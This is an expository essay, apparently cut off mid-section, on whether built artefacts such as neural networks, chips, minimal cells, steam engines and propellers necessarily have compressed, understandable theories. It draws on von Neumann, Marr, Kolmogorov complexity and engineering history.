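# Can what is built always be understood? Construction, compression and explanation in complex systems

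## What it would mean for an artefact to have no compressed theory

People often make things that work before anyone can explain why. An artefact is anything people make to do a job, whether they design it part by part, find it by search or train it on examples. A compressed theory of an artefact is an account much shorter than its full description that still answers the questions people ask about it. A suspension bridge has one, because an engineer can use a few pages of mechanics to work out what load the deck will bear without listing the rivets. A large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that no person chose, has no agreed theory of that kind so far. Mathematicians and computer scientists have asked some form of the question of whether such a theory must exist since the 1940s. People easily confuse this question with whether anyone could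 find the theory and whether a person who had it could understand it.

### Von Neumann on visual analogy

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture given at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann raised the possibility that some objects are already the simplest descriptions of themselves. He started from a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had simplified the nerve cell to a "formal neuron", a switch that fires after a fixed delay if enough of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs is. They proved that a finite network of such switches can in principle carry out any behaviour that someone can define completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Conversely, as von Neumann remarked, it is obvious that the behaviour of any such network can be defined in this way. He doubted,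 however, that people could always supply the definition.

A triangle made of three straight lines that meet in pairs is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their sides, and triangles indicated only by shading. A definition can be extended to cover each of these cases, but it gets longer each time and its boundaries remain vague. Triangles are a tiny part of the shapes that people can recognise as alike, and similarity of shape is a tiny part of visual analogy. Von Neumann would not guess whether a full account of visual analogy would need thousands of volumes, millions, or some wholly impractical number. He thought it possible that the wiring of the visual brain was itself "the simplest logical expression or definition of this principle".

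In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann argued that it takes less effort to state what a simple machine does than to draw its circuit, but that past some level of complexity the reverse is true. He suggested that the wiring of the visual brain might be shorter than any other description of what it does. That description would still be long. He estimated that the visual brain makes up about a fifth of the whole brain, or roughly two billion relays, though he admitted that his figures were not very good.

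Von Neumann supported this claim with a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, which he said he was twisting a little. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures for print, could not find a theorem that fitted and wrote to Gödel to ask. Gödel guessed that von Neumann had in mind his result that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. That result implies that describing what certain mechanisms do takes more abstract terms than describing the mechanisms themselves. But Gödel added that it implies nothing about the number of symbols, and the description of what they do may well need fewer. He thought the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other, was a closer match for von Neumann's idea. No procedure predicts everything such a machine will do, so a complete description of its behaviour would have to list infinitely many cases, if only descriptions that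 settle every case count as complete. Von Neumann's claim about brains would then be a finite version of this, which Gödel rightly called a conjecture.

Von Neumann still wanted a new logical theory of complicated automata. He expected that logic would have to become more like neurology in the process, to a much greater extent than the reverse.

### Marr's two types of theory

David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reached nearly the same idea through his work on getting computers to see. He split the solution to an information-processing problem into a statement of what the system computes and why, and an algorithm that specifies how. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies. The mathematics is the same whether a serial computer runs the Fast Fourier Transform or an optical device does the work in parallel with coherent light.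 Once somebody has worked out the mathematics, nobody has to do it again. Marr said that a problem that can be split in this way has a Type 1 theory.

Some problems may not be divisible into separate parts, because many processes solve them by acting at once and the interaction of those processes "is its own simplest description". Marr called this a Type 2 theory, and his candidate was protein folding. A long chain of amino acids flails in a fluid while many forces act on it. At each moment only a few of the possible interactions matter, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave some interactions out, so if most of them are crucial at some stage of the folding, every simplified theory will fail somewhere. The most promising work Marr could point to in 1977 used brute force, modelling the chain in detail and running the whole model until it settled.

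According to Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers*, calculating a protein's folded shape by brute force exhausts the available computing power for all but the smallest proteins, and small errors in the forces make the result wrong because the folded shape is only slightly more stable than its rivals. AlphaFold, a deep learning system from Google DeepMind, now predicts folded structures from large datasets instead. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, treats this as a case of science advancing without a simple theory. AlphaFold is certainly evidence that a good predictor can do without one, but it doesn't settle whether folding itself has a simple theory or how the chain reaches its final shape.

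Marr warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that there is none. He thought people could miss one because writing a large program takes hundreds of small administrative decisions. Even when the program works, these can hide the few decisions that would have revealed the theory.

Marr was just as worried about the opposite mistake, which is to take a neat approximation for the true theory. Bela Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in simple statistics of their brightness, taken over single points or pairs of points. The proposal was simple and fitted much of the data, but Julesz later found textures that differ in their pair statistics and that people still cannot tell apart. Marr explained the same ability by a rather messy set of grouping processes, and he suspected that Julesz's theory was only an approximation to something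 like it. He thought English grammar might turn out the same way.

In a footnote, Marr described a spectrum between the two types and traced it to physics. Electrical forces normally act independently of gravity, so a theorist can treat each alone. In a folding protein, however, several influences of roughly equal weight act together. Most systems presumably fall somewhere in between, and Marr conceded that even his cleaner theories of vision depended on Type 2 pieces.

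### Behaviour, mechanism and process

Marr was writing about programs that people had typed in. In a trained neural network, nobody typed in the part that matters.

A neural network is a long calculation that simple units carry out in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result goes to units in the next layer. If the input is a photograph, the first numbers are the brightnesses of its pixels and the last might be scores for "cat" and "dog". Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, which start as random numbers. A training program feeds the network an example and measures how far the output is from the desired one with a single number, the loss. It then uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight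 slightly would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats the process with more examples. People choose the network's layout, the loss and the data, but not the weights, and no step requires anyone to know what a particular weight is for.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Engineers can inspect every weight and every step of the calculation, yet neither Lillicrap nor Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They concluded that researchers should look for a theory of learning, in brains as well as in machines.

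"A theory of the network" can mean a theory of its behaviour (which outputs go with which inputs), of its mechanism (how the weights get from one to the other), or of the process that produced it. People switch between these meanings without noticing. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) discusses an earlier attempt to apply Marr's scheme to a Deep Q-Network, a system that learns from rewards which actions to take. That attempt treated the learning algorithm as the network's algorithm. The learning algorithm is a fair description of the process that produced the network, but it doesn't explain what the finished network does with an input. Without further interpretation, the only available explanation is the weight-by-weight calculation. Marr's division may also be hard to apply here because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, neural networks blur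 the line between an algorithm and the hardware or software that carries it out.

A short theory of an artefact's behaviour, its mechanism or the process that produced it doesn't necessarily give us a short theory of the others. Von Neumann suggested that a mechanism might be the shortest description of a behaviour. For Lillicrap and Kording, the process is far easier to describe than its result. Their example of a compact behaviour is noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games but can be played without losing by following three rules. They know of no compact way to judge a position in Go, and any small set of rules leaves out much that would still improve play.

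But a short description can be useless, as Marr had noticed in the case of chess. Exhaustive search solves chess in principle, by trying every line of play to the end and picking the best. The same holds for Go. Perfect play in either game therefore has a description a few lines long, but no computer could ever finish running it. Lillicrap and Kording argue that we lack a description that is both short and usable.

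### Measuring the shortest description

Calling a description the shortest requires a measure of length that doesn't depend on anyone's prose style. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), as the length in bits of the shortest program, counting any input it needs, that prints x and then stops. Almost anything, including a list of network weights, can be written as a string of bits and therefore has a Kolmogorov complexity.

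A short program can generate a million digits of π, even though the digits look like noise and take about 3.3 million bits to write out plainly. Gibbons, in *Unbounded Spigot Algorithms for the Digits of Pi*, reprints a C program of under 140 characters, by Dik Winter and Achim Flammenkamp, that produces the first 15,000 digits. A program with no built-in limit needs only the number of digits as an extra input, and "one million" takes about 20 bits to write. The string's K is therefore tiny compared with its length.

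A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly cannot be compressed much. There are 2^n possible records of n flips but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so at most one record in 2^k has a program that saves more than k bits. With k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. For nearly every record, the shortest program is in effect "print the following", followed by the whole record. Such records make precise von Neumann's idea of an object that is its own simplest description.

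The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a compiler for another, and the compiler's length does not depend on x.

K is stricter than a compressed theory, because the program has to reproduce x bit for bit. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten. By a formula that Grünwald and Vitányi give, the shortest program that outputs a million flips of it will be about 469,000 bits long. But "independent flips, 90 per cent heads" is a good theory of the coin, because it answers most of the questions anyone would ask. Only someone who wanted to know how a particular flip came out would need the rest. A large K for a network's weights would therefore not settle whether the network has a compressed theory, because that also depends on which questions the theory has to answer.

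### Existing, finding, grasping

The digits of π are also a good case for keeping existence apart from discovery. Give someone the million digits without a label and let her try to shrink the file. An ordinary compression program such as gzip will find that only ten symbols occur and very little else. She might reasonably conclude that the string has no pattern, and she would be wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, insists on this difference between a mathematical truth and our knowledge of it: K(x) has a definite value even for the many strings whose value nobody can compute. (No general method computes it for every string, which also limits what anyone can prove about the absence of a short theory.)

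Having a short program is clearly not enough to understand what it produces. Winter and Flammenkamp wrote theirs to be as obscure as possible. A reader who has it holds a very short description of 15,000 digits of π, and can run it and check that it works, but she is unlikely to see why π comes out until somebody shows her the infinite series behind it. Whether understanding is just compression of the right sort is a separate question.

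Lillicrap and Kording left all of this open for trained networks. There may be an intermediate language in which people could explain how a trained network works. Their demanding test for such a language was whether programmers could use it to write a strong Go player or image recogniser directly, without training. There may be no such language, in which case they thought researchers should start looking for a proof. Or there may be an explanation that humans can never follow but a more capable intelligence could. They reported in 2019 that engineers had already compressed networks for ImageNet, a standard test of photograph recognition, to about 100,000 parameters, but nobody could understand these smaller networks either.

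## Whether making a thing gives knowledge of how it works

Engineers built the networks that Lillicrap and Kording wrote about, and even shrank them, but could not explain them. This can seem odd because people tend to assume that whoever makes a thing knows how it works. Some philosophers have gone further and held that only the maker of a thing can fully know it.

### Vico and Feynman

The best-known version of this claim comes from Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples. In his 1710 treatise *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians*, he held that the true and the made are interchangeable, so people fully know only what they have made. Commentators call this the verum-factum principle, from the Latin words for "true" and "made". Daboin, in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, connects it with Vico's answer to scepticism and his criticism of Descartes,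 who started from the certainty that he was thinking. Vico objected that a mind perceives itself but did not make itself, so it can be sure that it thinks without knowing how thinking works.

According to the encyclopedia article *The New Science of Giambattista Vico*, Vico thought people could know mathematical truths because people had created mathematics, whereas Descartes thought those truths were unchanging and external to humanity. Vico defended the study of history on the same grounds. The idea that only a thing's creator can fully understand it goes back at least to Augustine in the fifth century.

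Even in mathematics, the principle that making a thing gives knowledge of how it works holds rather loosely. Defining a circle fixes every digit of π but doesn't reveal the millionth. People who make something by writing down its rules know the rules, but working out what follows from them is a separate task that can take centuries. The principle is most plausible when a maker chooses every part for a reason and assembles the parts herself. It is less plausible for a baker, who relies on yeast to make the dough rise and may not know how it does so.

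The physicist Richard Feynman, who died in 1988, left this sentence on his last blackboard at Caltech: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* notes that synthetic biologists, who engineer living things, quote it more than anything else he said. The sentence is equivalent to "whatever I understand, I can create", but it does not imply "whatever I can create, I understand".

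Even the claim that creating is necessary looks wrong if "create" means "build". Astronomers have a good theory of why stars shine but cannot build one. Feynman may have meant something closer to deriving a result from scratch, since another line on the board is about solving known problems for oneself. Colosimo (2012) took that line as a title, *Know how to solve every problem that has been solved*. This reading makes the slogan more believable but less useful to a bioengineer, because deriving a result takes a good deal of understanding and copying a genome may take very little.

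### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of very simple machines whose behaviour looks complicated, and drew from them a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, which introduces a computer simulation of the machines, the law means that guessing a mechanism's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour. People who watch the vehicles will want to describe them in psychological terms, even though, as Braitenberg wrote in a passage quoted in University of Sussex lecture notes, "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves".

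One of these vehicles has two wheels side by side, each with its own motor, and a light sensor on each side at the front. The sensors give higher readings in brighter light. The vehicle turns toward whichever wheel is slower. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor reads 2.

The builder can run a wire from each sensor to the motor on the same side, so that more light makes that motor run faster. The left wheel then turns at speed 3 and the right wheel at speed 2, and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. If she crosses the wires, the speeds swap and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. This vehicle, which Braitenberg called aggressive, speeds up as it gets closer, until it hits the lamp.

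She could also leave the wires uncrossed and make each signal slow its motor from a resting speed of, say, 10. The left wheel then turns at 10 − 3 = 7 and the right wheel at 10 − 2 = 8. This vehicle also turns towards the lamp, but it slows down on the way and stops nearby, which Braitenberg described as love.

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Direction | Speed as the light gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
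| Uncrossed, light speeds motor up | 3 | 2 | away from lamp | rises |
| Crossed, light speeds motor up | 2 | 3 | towards lamp | rises |
| Uncrossed, light slows motor down | 7 | 8 | towards lamp | falls |
| Crossed, light slows motor down | 8 | 7 | away from lamp | falls |

The two vehicles that seek the lamp steer by the same rule. How sharply each vehicle turns left depends on its right wheel's speed minus its left wheel's. The left and right sensor readings are s_L and s_R, the strength of the wires is k, and the resting speed is b. With crossed wires that speed the motors up, the difference is k·s_L − k·s_R. With uncrossed wires that slow them down, it is (b − k·s_R) − (b − k·s_L), which also equals k·s_L − k·s_R. An observer who records only how sharply the vehicle turns for each pair of readings cannot tell which wiring it has.

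Measuring the forward speed as well would separate these two, but other candidates remain. A vehicle could have all four wires at half strength, with each sensor speeding up the opposite motor and slowing down the near one. It would steer by the same rule, at a constant speed. Replacing a single wire with two half-strength wires running side by side does not change the behaviour in any situation, so watching the vehicle cannot reveal the substitution.

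Braitenberg also warned that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity (quoted in Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors*, 2015). The third vehicle does only one subtraction per wheel, but someone who saw it brake gently in front of a lamp might well suppose that it measured the distance and planned where to stop.

A short theory explains how the vehicles work, and the builder knows it before she starts building, while the observer has to find it. So the law is about how hard a theory is to find, and it assumes that the builder chose the wiring for a reason. Someone who tried random wirings until a vehicle moved toward the light would have little advantage over the observer beyond being able to open the vehicle and look.

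### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Looking inside a system may reveal less about how it works than we would hope. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made this point about his own field in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He imagined biologists who obtain many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles at short range, and try to work out which damaged component causes which fault. This should tell them which components the radio needs, but not what any of them does. Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether they could repair a broken radio.

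Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a version of this on a real device. They wanted a device more complex than a radio but still completely understood by engineers, and chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I home computer. The Atari games console used a nearly identical chip, the 6507. A group called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. A simulation based on this reconstruction could run the original Atari games.

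Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow to play and had no working joystick, so the chip only started each game up. But they could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, which is far more complete than any record neuroscientists have of a brain.

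They also knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that the instruction needs, such as the arithmetic unit, which can add the numbers held in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

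To imitate studies of brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for exactly one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors in the chip.) The transistors needed for only one game do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and that game happened to need a job that the others did not. It would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, which the chip reads from memory.

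The correlations were just as misleading. Neuroscientists often look for nerve cells whose activity rises and falls with some feature of what an animal sees, so Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors tracked brightness closely, but they knew that none of the five they show was directly connected with it. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs showed almost no correlation, as if each switched independently, but assuming independence gave very poor predictions of how often many of them switched together. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked like brain waves, but they learned little from these about how information flowed.

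Other analyses were partly right. Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the future activity of another, correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. However, it missed the influence in the other direction in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly suggested that two independent parts of the decoder communicate. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Knowing about these features does little to explain how the chip computes, and no analysis recovered the hierarchy of instructions, adders and gates.

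The 6502 certainly has a compressed theory, because its designers worked from one. These methods failed to find it, which is a clear example of Marr's warning that not finding a theory is poor evidence that there isn't one. The reconstruction also shows that people can copy a system without being able to explain it. Anyone with the full list of connections can run a perfect simulation of the 6502, even without knowing what a register is.

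There are good objections to applying this to brains. Jonas and Kording themselves advised scepticism about generalising, since brains are analogue, work far more in parallel and evolved rather than being designed by a small team. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise a brain as it does a chip. If it can't, there may be no short, textbook-style account of the brain. But that would be a weak defence of the methods, because they failed on a device that does have such an account.

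A more serious objection is that the test left out much of what good experimenters do. They try to isolate one ability at a time, while Jonas and Kording ran whole games. Jonas and Kording conceded that the results would have meant much more if they had made the chip repeat a single addition and then damaged it. They also thought that better theories would have been the most obvious help, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the aim as highlighting deficiencies in the "understanding" that current analysis gets from large datasets. The study is good evidence of those deficiencies, but it doesn't show that a patient experimenter with the right hypotheses would have failed.

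### The minimal cell

Synthetic biologists have built a cell from parts that, unlike those of the 6502, nobody designed. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a smaller genome than any independently replicating cell found in nature. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) describes how they did it. The team started with the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of animals such as goats, and cut it from about 1,079,000 DNA letters to 531,000, leaving 473 genes. They made the shortened genome from chemicals and transplanted it into a cell of a related species, which it then took over.

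According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, the team first used existing knowledge of each gene, taken from databases, to design a theoretical minimal genome. They synthesised it in eight segments but did not get a living cell. So they turned to a method closer to Lazebnik's metal particles. They used transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a genome at random, to disrupt genes in living cells and see which cells kept growing. This was difficult because two genes may do the same job, in which case a cell can survive the loss of either one but not both. The team reached syn3.0 after three rounds of designing, building and testing.

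The method showed which genes to keep but not what they did. The team could not give a specific function for 149 of the 473 genes, almost a third, even though it had written out every letter of these genes and ordered the chemicals to make them. *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* divides the 149 into 84 genes that had only a general label, such as "binds DNA", and 65 that did not have even that.

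It is hard to say exactly how far the number has fallen, because much of the later work uses another strain, syn3A, which has 19 extra genes and grows into more regular cells. Breuer and colleagues counted 91 genes of unclear function among its 452 protein-coding genes in 2019, and *Toward the Complete Functional Characterization of a Minimal Bacterial Proteome* (Bianchi, Pelletier and colleagues, 2022) still put the figure at about 90. Neither figure is directly comparable with 149, because the set of genes and the standards for calling a function known both differ.

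The newest count for syn3.0 itself is in Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*. They took 56 proteins that two analyses from 2016 had left entirely unexplained, and compared their sequences and AlphaFold-predicted shapes with databases of known proteins. They found informative similarities for 16. These are computational predictions that still need to be tested in the laboratory. Biologists have made progress in ten years, but the smallest genome they can build still contains dozens of genes they can't explain.

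Some of the original 149 genes may have been less mysterious than they looked. Danchin (2021), in *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells*, points out that evolution conserves functions better than sequences, so a gene with an unfamiliar sequence may do a familiar job. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, had recommended searching as an engineer would, by asking what functions a cell needs and then looking for the genes that supply them. Mushegian and colleagues report that knowledge of what such bacteria need has since led to proposed functions for several dozen of these genes. Jonas and Kording would have had the same advantage if they had known to look for adders.

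Researchers can also predict much about the cell without understanding everything about it. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated syn3A in space and time through its whole cell cycle of about 100 minutes. ScienceBlog reports that the simulation relies partly on an artificial force to push the two daughter chromosomes apart, because nobody knows how the real cell separates them.

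I think the cell is an unfair test of Vico's principle, because the team mostly copied what evolution had produced and decided what to leave out. That we still say they made the cell shows how little the ordinary sense of "make" requires. The team kept genes whose function they didn't know because cells without them died or grew badly. That was a reason to include the genes, but it didn't explain how they worked.

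### Structure and function

Even a complete physical description of an artefact may leave out what it is for. The philosopher of technology Peter Kroes distinguishes an artefact's structure (its materials, shape and connections) from its function, and argues that a statement about function does not follow logically from a description of structure. We can learn from physics that pressing a lever opens a valve, but not that opening the valve is the lever's purpose, or that a lever which doesn't open it is broken, because those judgements also depend on what people wanted. A broken radio obeys the same physics as a working one. Nearly the same structure can also serve different purposes, as when almost the same chip was used as the processor in a home computer, the Apple I, and in a games machine, the Atari.

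A system's function doesn't determine its structure either. Two vehicles with different wiring can both drive toward a lamp, and unrelated genes can perform the same function in different bacteria.

Structure does not logically determine function, but in practice people can often work out what a device is for by examining it. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar pump can usually tell that it is a pump, because she knows what people tend to want from machines and which shapes serve those purposes. Kroes's argument is also compatible with theories of mechanism, since someone could explain how each part of a device acts on the next without knowing why anyone wanted the device. But to know what a part is for, they would also need information about its surroundings or history.

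Kroes's argument does not apply directly to bacterial genes, because nobody intended them to do anything. But biologists face a similar difficulty when they infer what a protein does from its shape. Mushegian and colleagues found that one essential gene of syn3.0 encodes a protein resembling DarT, a toxin that some bacteria produce. The protein lacks all four amino acids that DarT needs for its chemistry, so it probably can't work as DarT does. In some similar cases, a gene may seem essential only because disrupting it damages a neighbouring gene. Mushegian and colleagues do not think this explains why cells die without the DarT-like gene, so the gene must have some other function, which the protein's resemblance to a toxin does little to identify.

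### What a design record contains

Jonas and Kording point out that people have a name for each module of the 6502, know which area of the silicon it covers, and know how its outputs depend on its inputs. This knowledge comes from the way the designers worked. A designer who wants an adder has to decide that something should add before she can lay out any transistors, so she has the explanation of the part before the part exists. If she writes that explanation down, later readers can treat the adder as a thing that adds and ignore the transistors inside it, which is the main reason the textbook account of the chip is so short.

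Even for a designed chip, the record covers only what the designers meant the parts to do, and the parts may do other things too. Programmers discovered that the original 6502 responds to instruction codes that its manual doesn't list. These extra operations were by-products of the way the chip decodes its official instructions, and some programmers used them.

Makers get no such record when they copy parts from something that already works, as the Venter Institute team did, or when they set a goal and let a blind search or the training of a network settle the details. They can keep the recipe and the results of every test, but they can't look up what a particular part is for, because nobody assigned it a purpose.

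## How working artefacts are made without a theory

When makers can't look up what a part is for, they have usually arrived at the design by trying things and keeping what worked. This requires a measure of success, a way of varying the design, a test, and a rule for keeping the better versions. Someone who wants a paper aeroplane to fly further can change one fold, throw the plane ten times, and keep the new fold if the average distance goes up. After fifty rounds she may have an excellent plane without knowing why it flies.

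None of the steps requires an explanation. She needs a tape measure, paper to fold in different ways, and the ability to tell which of two numbers is larger. A theory would help her choose which folds to try, and in practice people nearly always have some hunch. But if the hunch is wrong and the fold works anyway, she keeps the fold. She ends up with a design and a list of distances, neither of which contains the reasons for those distances.

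### Steam engines before thermodynamics

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston down into the partial vacuum. The piston pulled on a rocking beam, which lifted the pump rods. Newcomen relied on the discovery by seventeenth-century experimenters that air has weight and pushes into a vacuum. He didn't need to know how much work a given amount of heat can do, which nobody at the time could have told him.

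Later engineers improved the engine largely by measuring it. Their usual measure was "duty", the weight of water an engine could raise one foot per bushel of coal. Around 1770 John Smeaton surveyed working engines, built a small one for experiments, changed one feature at a time, and came close to doubling the duty.

James Watt had more of an explanation. While repairing a model Newcomen engine for the University of Glasgow, he noticed that it used far more steam than its cylinder could hold. The cold water that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder on every stroke, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal before it could do useful work. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. Watt therefore knew quite well why his engine was better than Newcomen's, but he had no way to tell how much further engines could improve.

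Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, took up that problem in a short book in 1824. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run in reverse, using work to carry heat from a cold place to a hot one. If another engine got more work out of the same heat, part of its work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the boiler. The two engines together could then produce work forever without using up any heat. If that is impossible, no engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures, whatever either engine is made of.

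Carnot still pictured heat as a fluid that did work by falling from hot to cold, with none of it used up. Rudolf Clausius corrected this in 1850 by combining Carnot's argument with the discovery that engines turn some of their heat into work. In modern terms, an engine takes in heat Qh at temperature Th and gives up heat Qc at temperature Tc, with both temperatures in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. Its work is Qh − Qc. In a reversible engine Qc/Tc equals Qh/Th, and in any real engine Qc/Tc is larger. The share of Qh that becomes work therefore cannot exceed 1 − Tc/Th.

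In a Watt engine with steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K), at least 1,000 × 313/373, or about 839, of every 1,000 joules of heat that the steam brings in must go out through the condenser. At most 161 joules, or 16 per cent, can become work. Watt's engines turned roughly 3 per cent of the heat from their coal into work, partly because much of that heat went up the chimney.

With the formula, an engineer can see how much room for improvement is left and where to look for more. The limit depends only on the two temperatures, which tinkering with one engine could not have shown. Filling the same engine with alcohol vapour instead of steam would leave the limit at 16 per cent if the temperatures stayed the same. Raising the steam to 180 °C (453 K), which takes a pressure of about ten atmospheres, would lift it to 1 − 313/453, or 31 per cent.

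Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf were already building high-pressure steam engines before Carnot published his theory of heat engines, and mine owners in Cornwall bought them because they saved coal. Thermodynamics explained the improvement afterwards. It began to guide engine design only later, as when Rudolf Diesel set out in the 1890s to build an engine on Carnot's principles.

### Durand and Lesley's propellers

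Newcomen had no theory of heat engines, whereas designers of aircraft propellers in 1916 had a theory they couldn't rely on. They could imagine a blade divided into short slices, treat each slice as a small wing that meets the air at its own speed and angle, and add up the forces. This method was unreliable because a spinning blade disturbs the air it is about to meet, and its slices do not act as separate wings.

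William Durand and Everett Lesley, at Stanford University, measured propellers instead. Their first report, *Experimental research on air propellers*, says they aimed to derive design factors from model forms spread "with some regularity" over the whole field of propeller design. They tested 48 models in a wind tunnel. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* (Durand and Lesley, 1919) added 16 more with other forms, blade sections or ratios of pitch to diameter. (Pitch is the distance a propeller would move forward in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood.) A designer could then look up the measured efficiency of a propeller similar to the one she had in mind.

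The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti describes these tests in *What engineers know and how they know it*, under the heading "Data for design". He called the method parameter variation. Engineers repeatedly measure a device's performance while systematically changing the features that define it, which gives them the numbers they need when no adequate theory can. The last chapter extends the idea into a "variation-selection model" for the growth of engineering knowledge as a whole.

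Durand and Lesley's parameter variation still relied on some theory. They needed some idea of which features mattered before they could vary them, and they needed a reason to think that a model resembles a full-sized propeller, which they took from the law of similitude. For propellers of the same shape, efficiency depends mainly on the ratio of forward speed to the product of diameter and turns per second. A nine-foot propeller that turns 20 times a second on an aircraft flying at 126 feet per second has a ratio of 126/(20 × 9), or 0.7. A three-foot model turning 30 times a second has the same ratio in a wind of 63 feet per second. An engineer can use this rule without knowing how air flows around the blades.

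The rule leaves out some effects, such as air friction, so it too needed testing. In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, Durand and Lesley measured five full-sized propellers on an aircraft and compared the results with those from models of the same shape.

In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, Durand and Lesley also tested the theory they had done without, using wind-tunnel tests of wing sections to predict the performance of model propellers. The prediction needs corrections for the angle at which each slice of the blade meets the air, the blade's proportions, speed and interference. According to the abstract, these corrections rest on experimental data or on "somewhat uncertain theoretical assumptions", and the situation is "far from satisfactory". A theory can be true enough for a physicist and still be no use to someone who has to choose a blade.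 Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001) treats checks of this kind as a regular part of what research engineers do.

The measurements could be described much more briefly than the tables suggested. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* plots the speed of the air behind the propeller against the speed of the blade tips, both as multiples of the flight speed. In the range that matters for flight, the points for each propeller fall on a straight line. The slope depends chiefly on the effective width of the blades, and the line's position depends on the effective pitch. An engineer can estimate both for a new propeller of a similar type. Trial and measurement supplied the material for this compressed theory, which was found because the tests covered the field evenly and included poor designs as well as good ones.

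### Thompson's evolved circuit

Durand and Lesley knew what a propeller blade was and which of its features to change. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, left nearly all of that to chance. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal wiring can be reset by software in an instant, and worked with a 10 by 10 corner of its 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could act as a simple logic gate and exchange signals with its four neighbours, and a string of 1,800 bits configured all 100.

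The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

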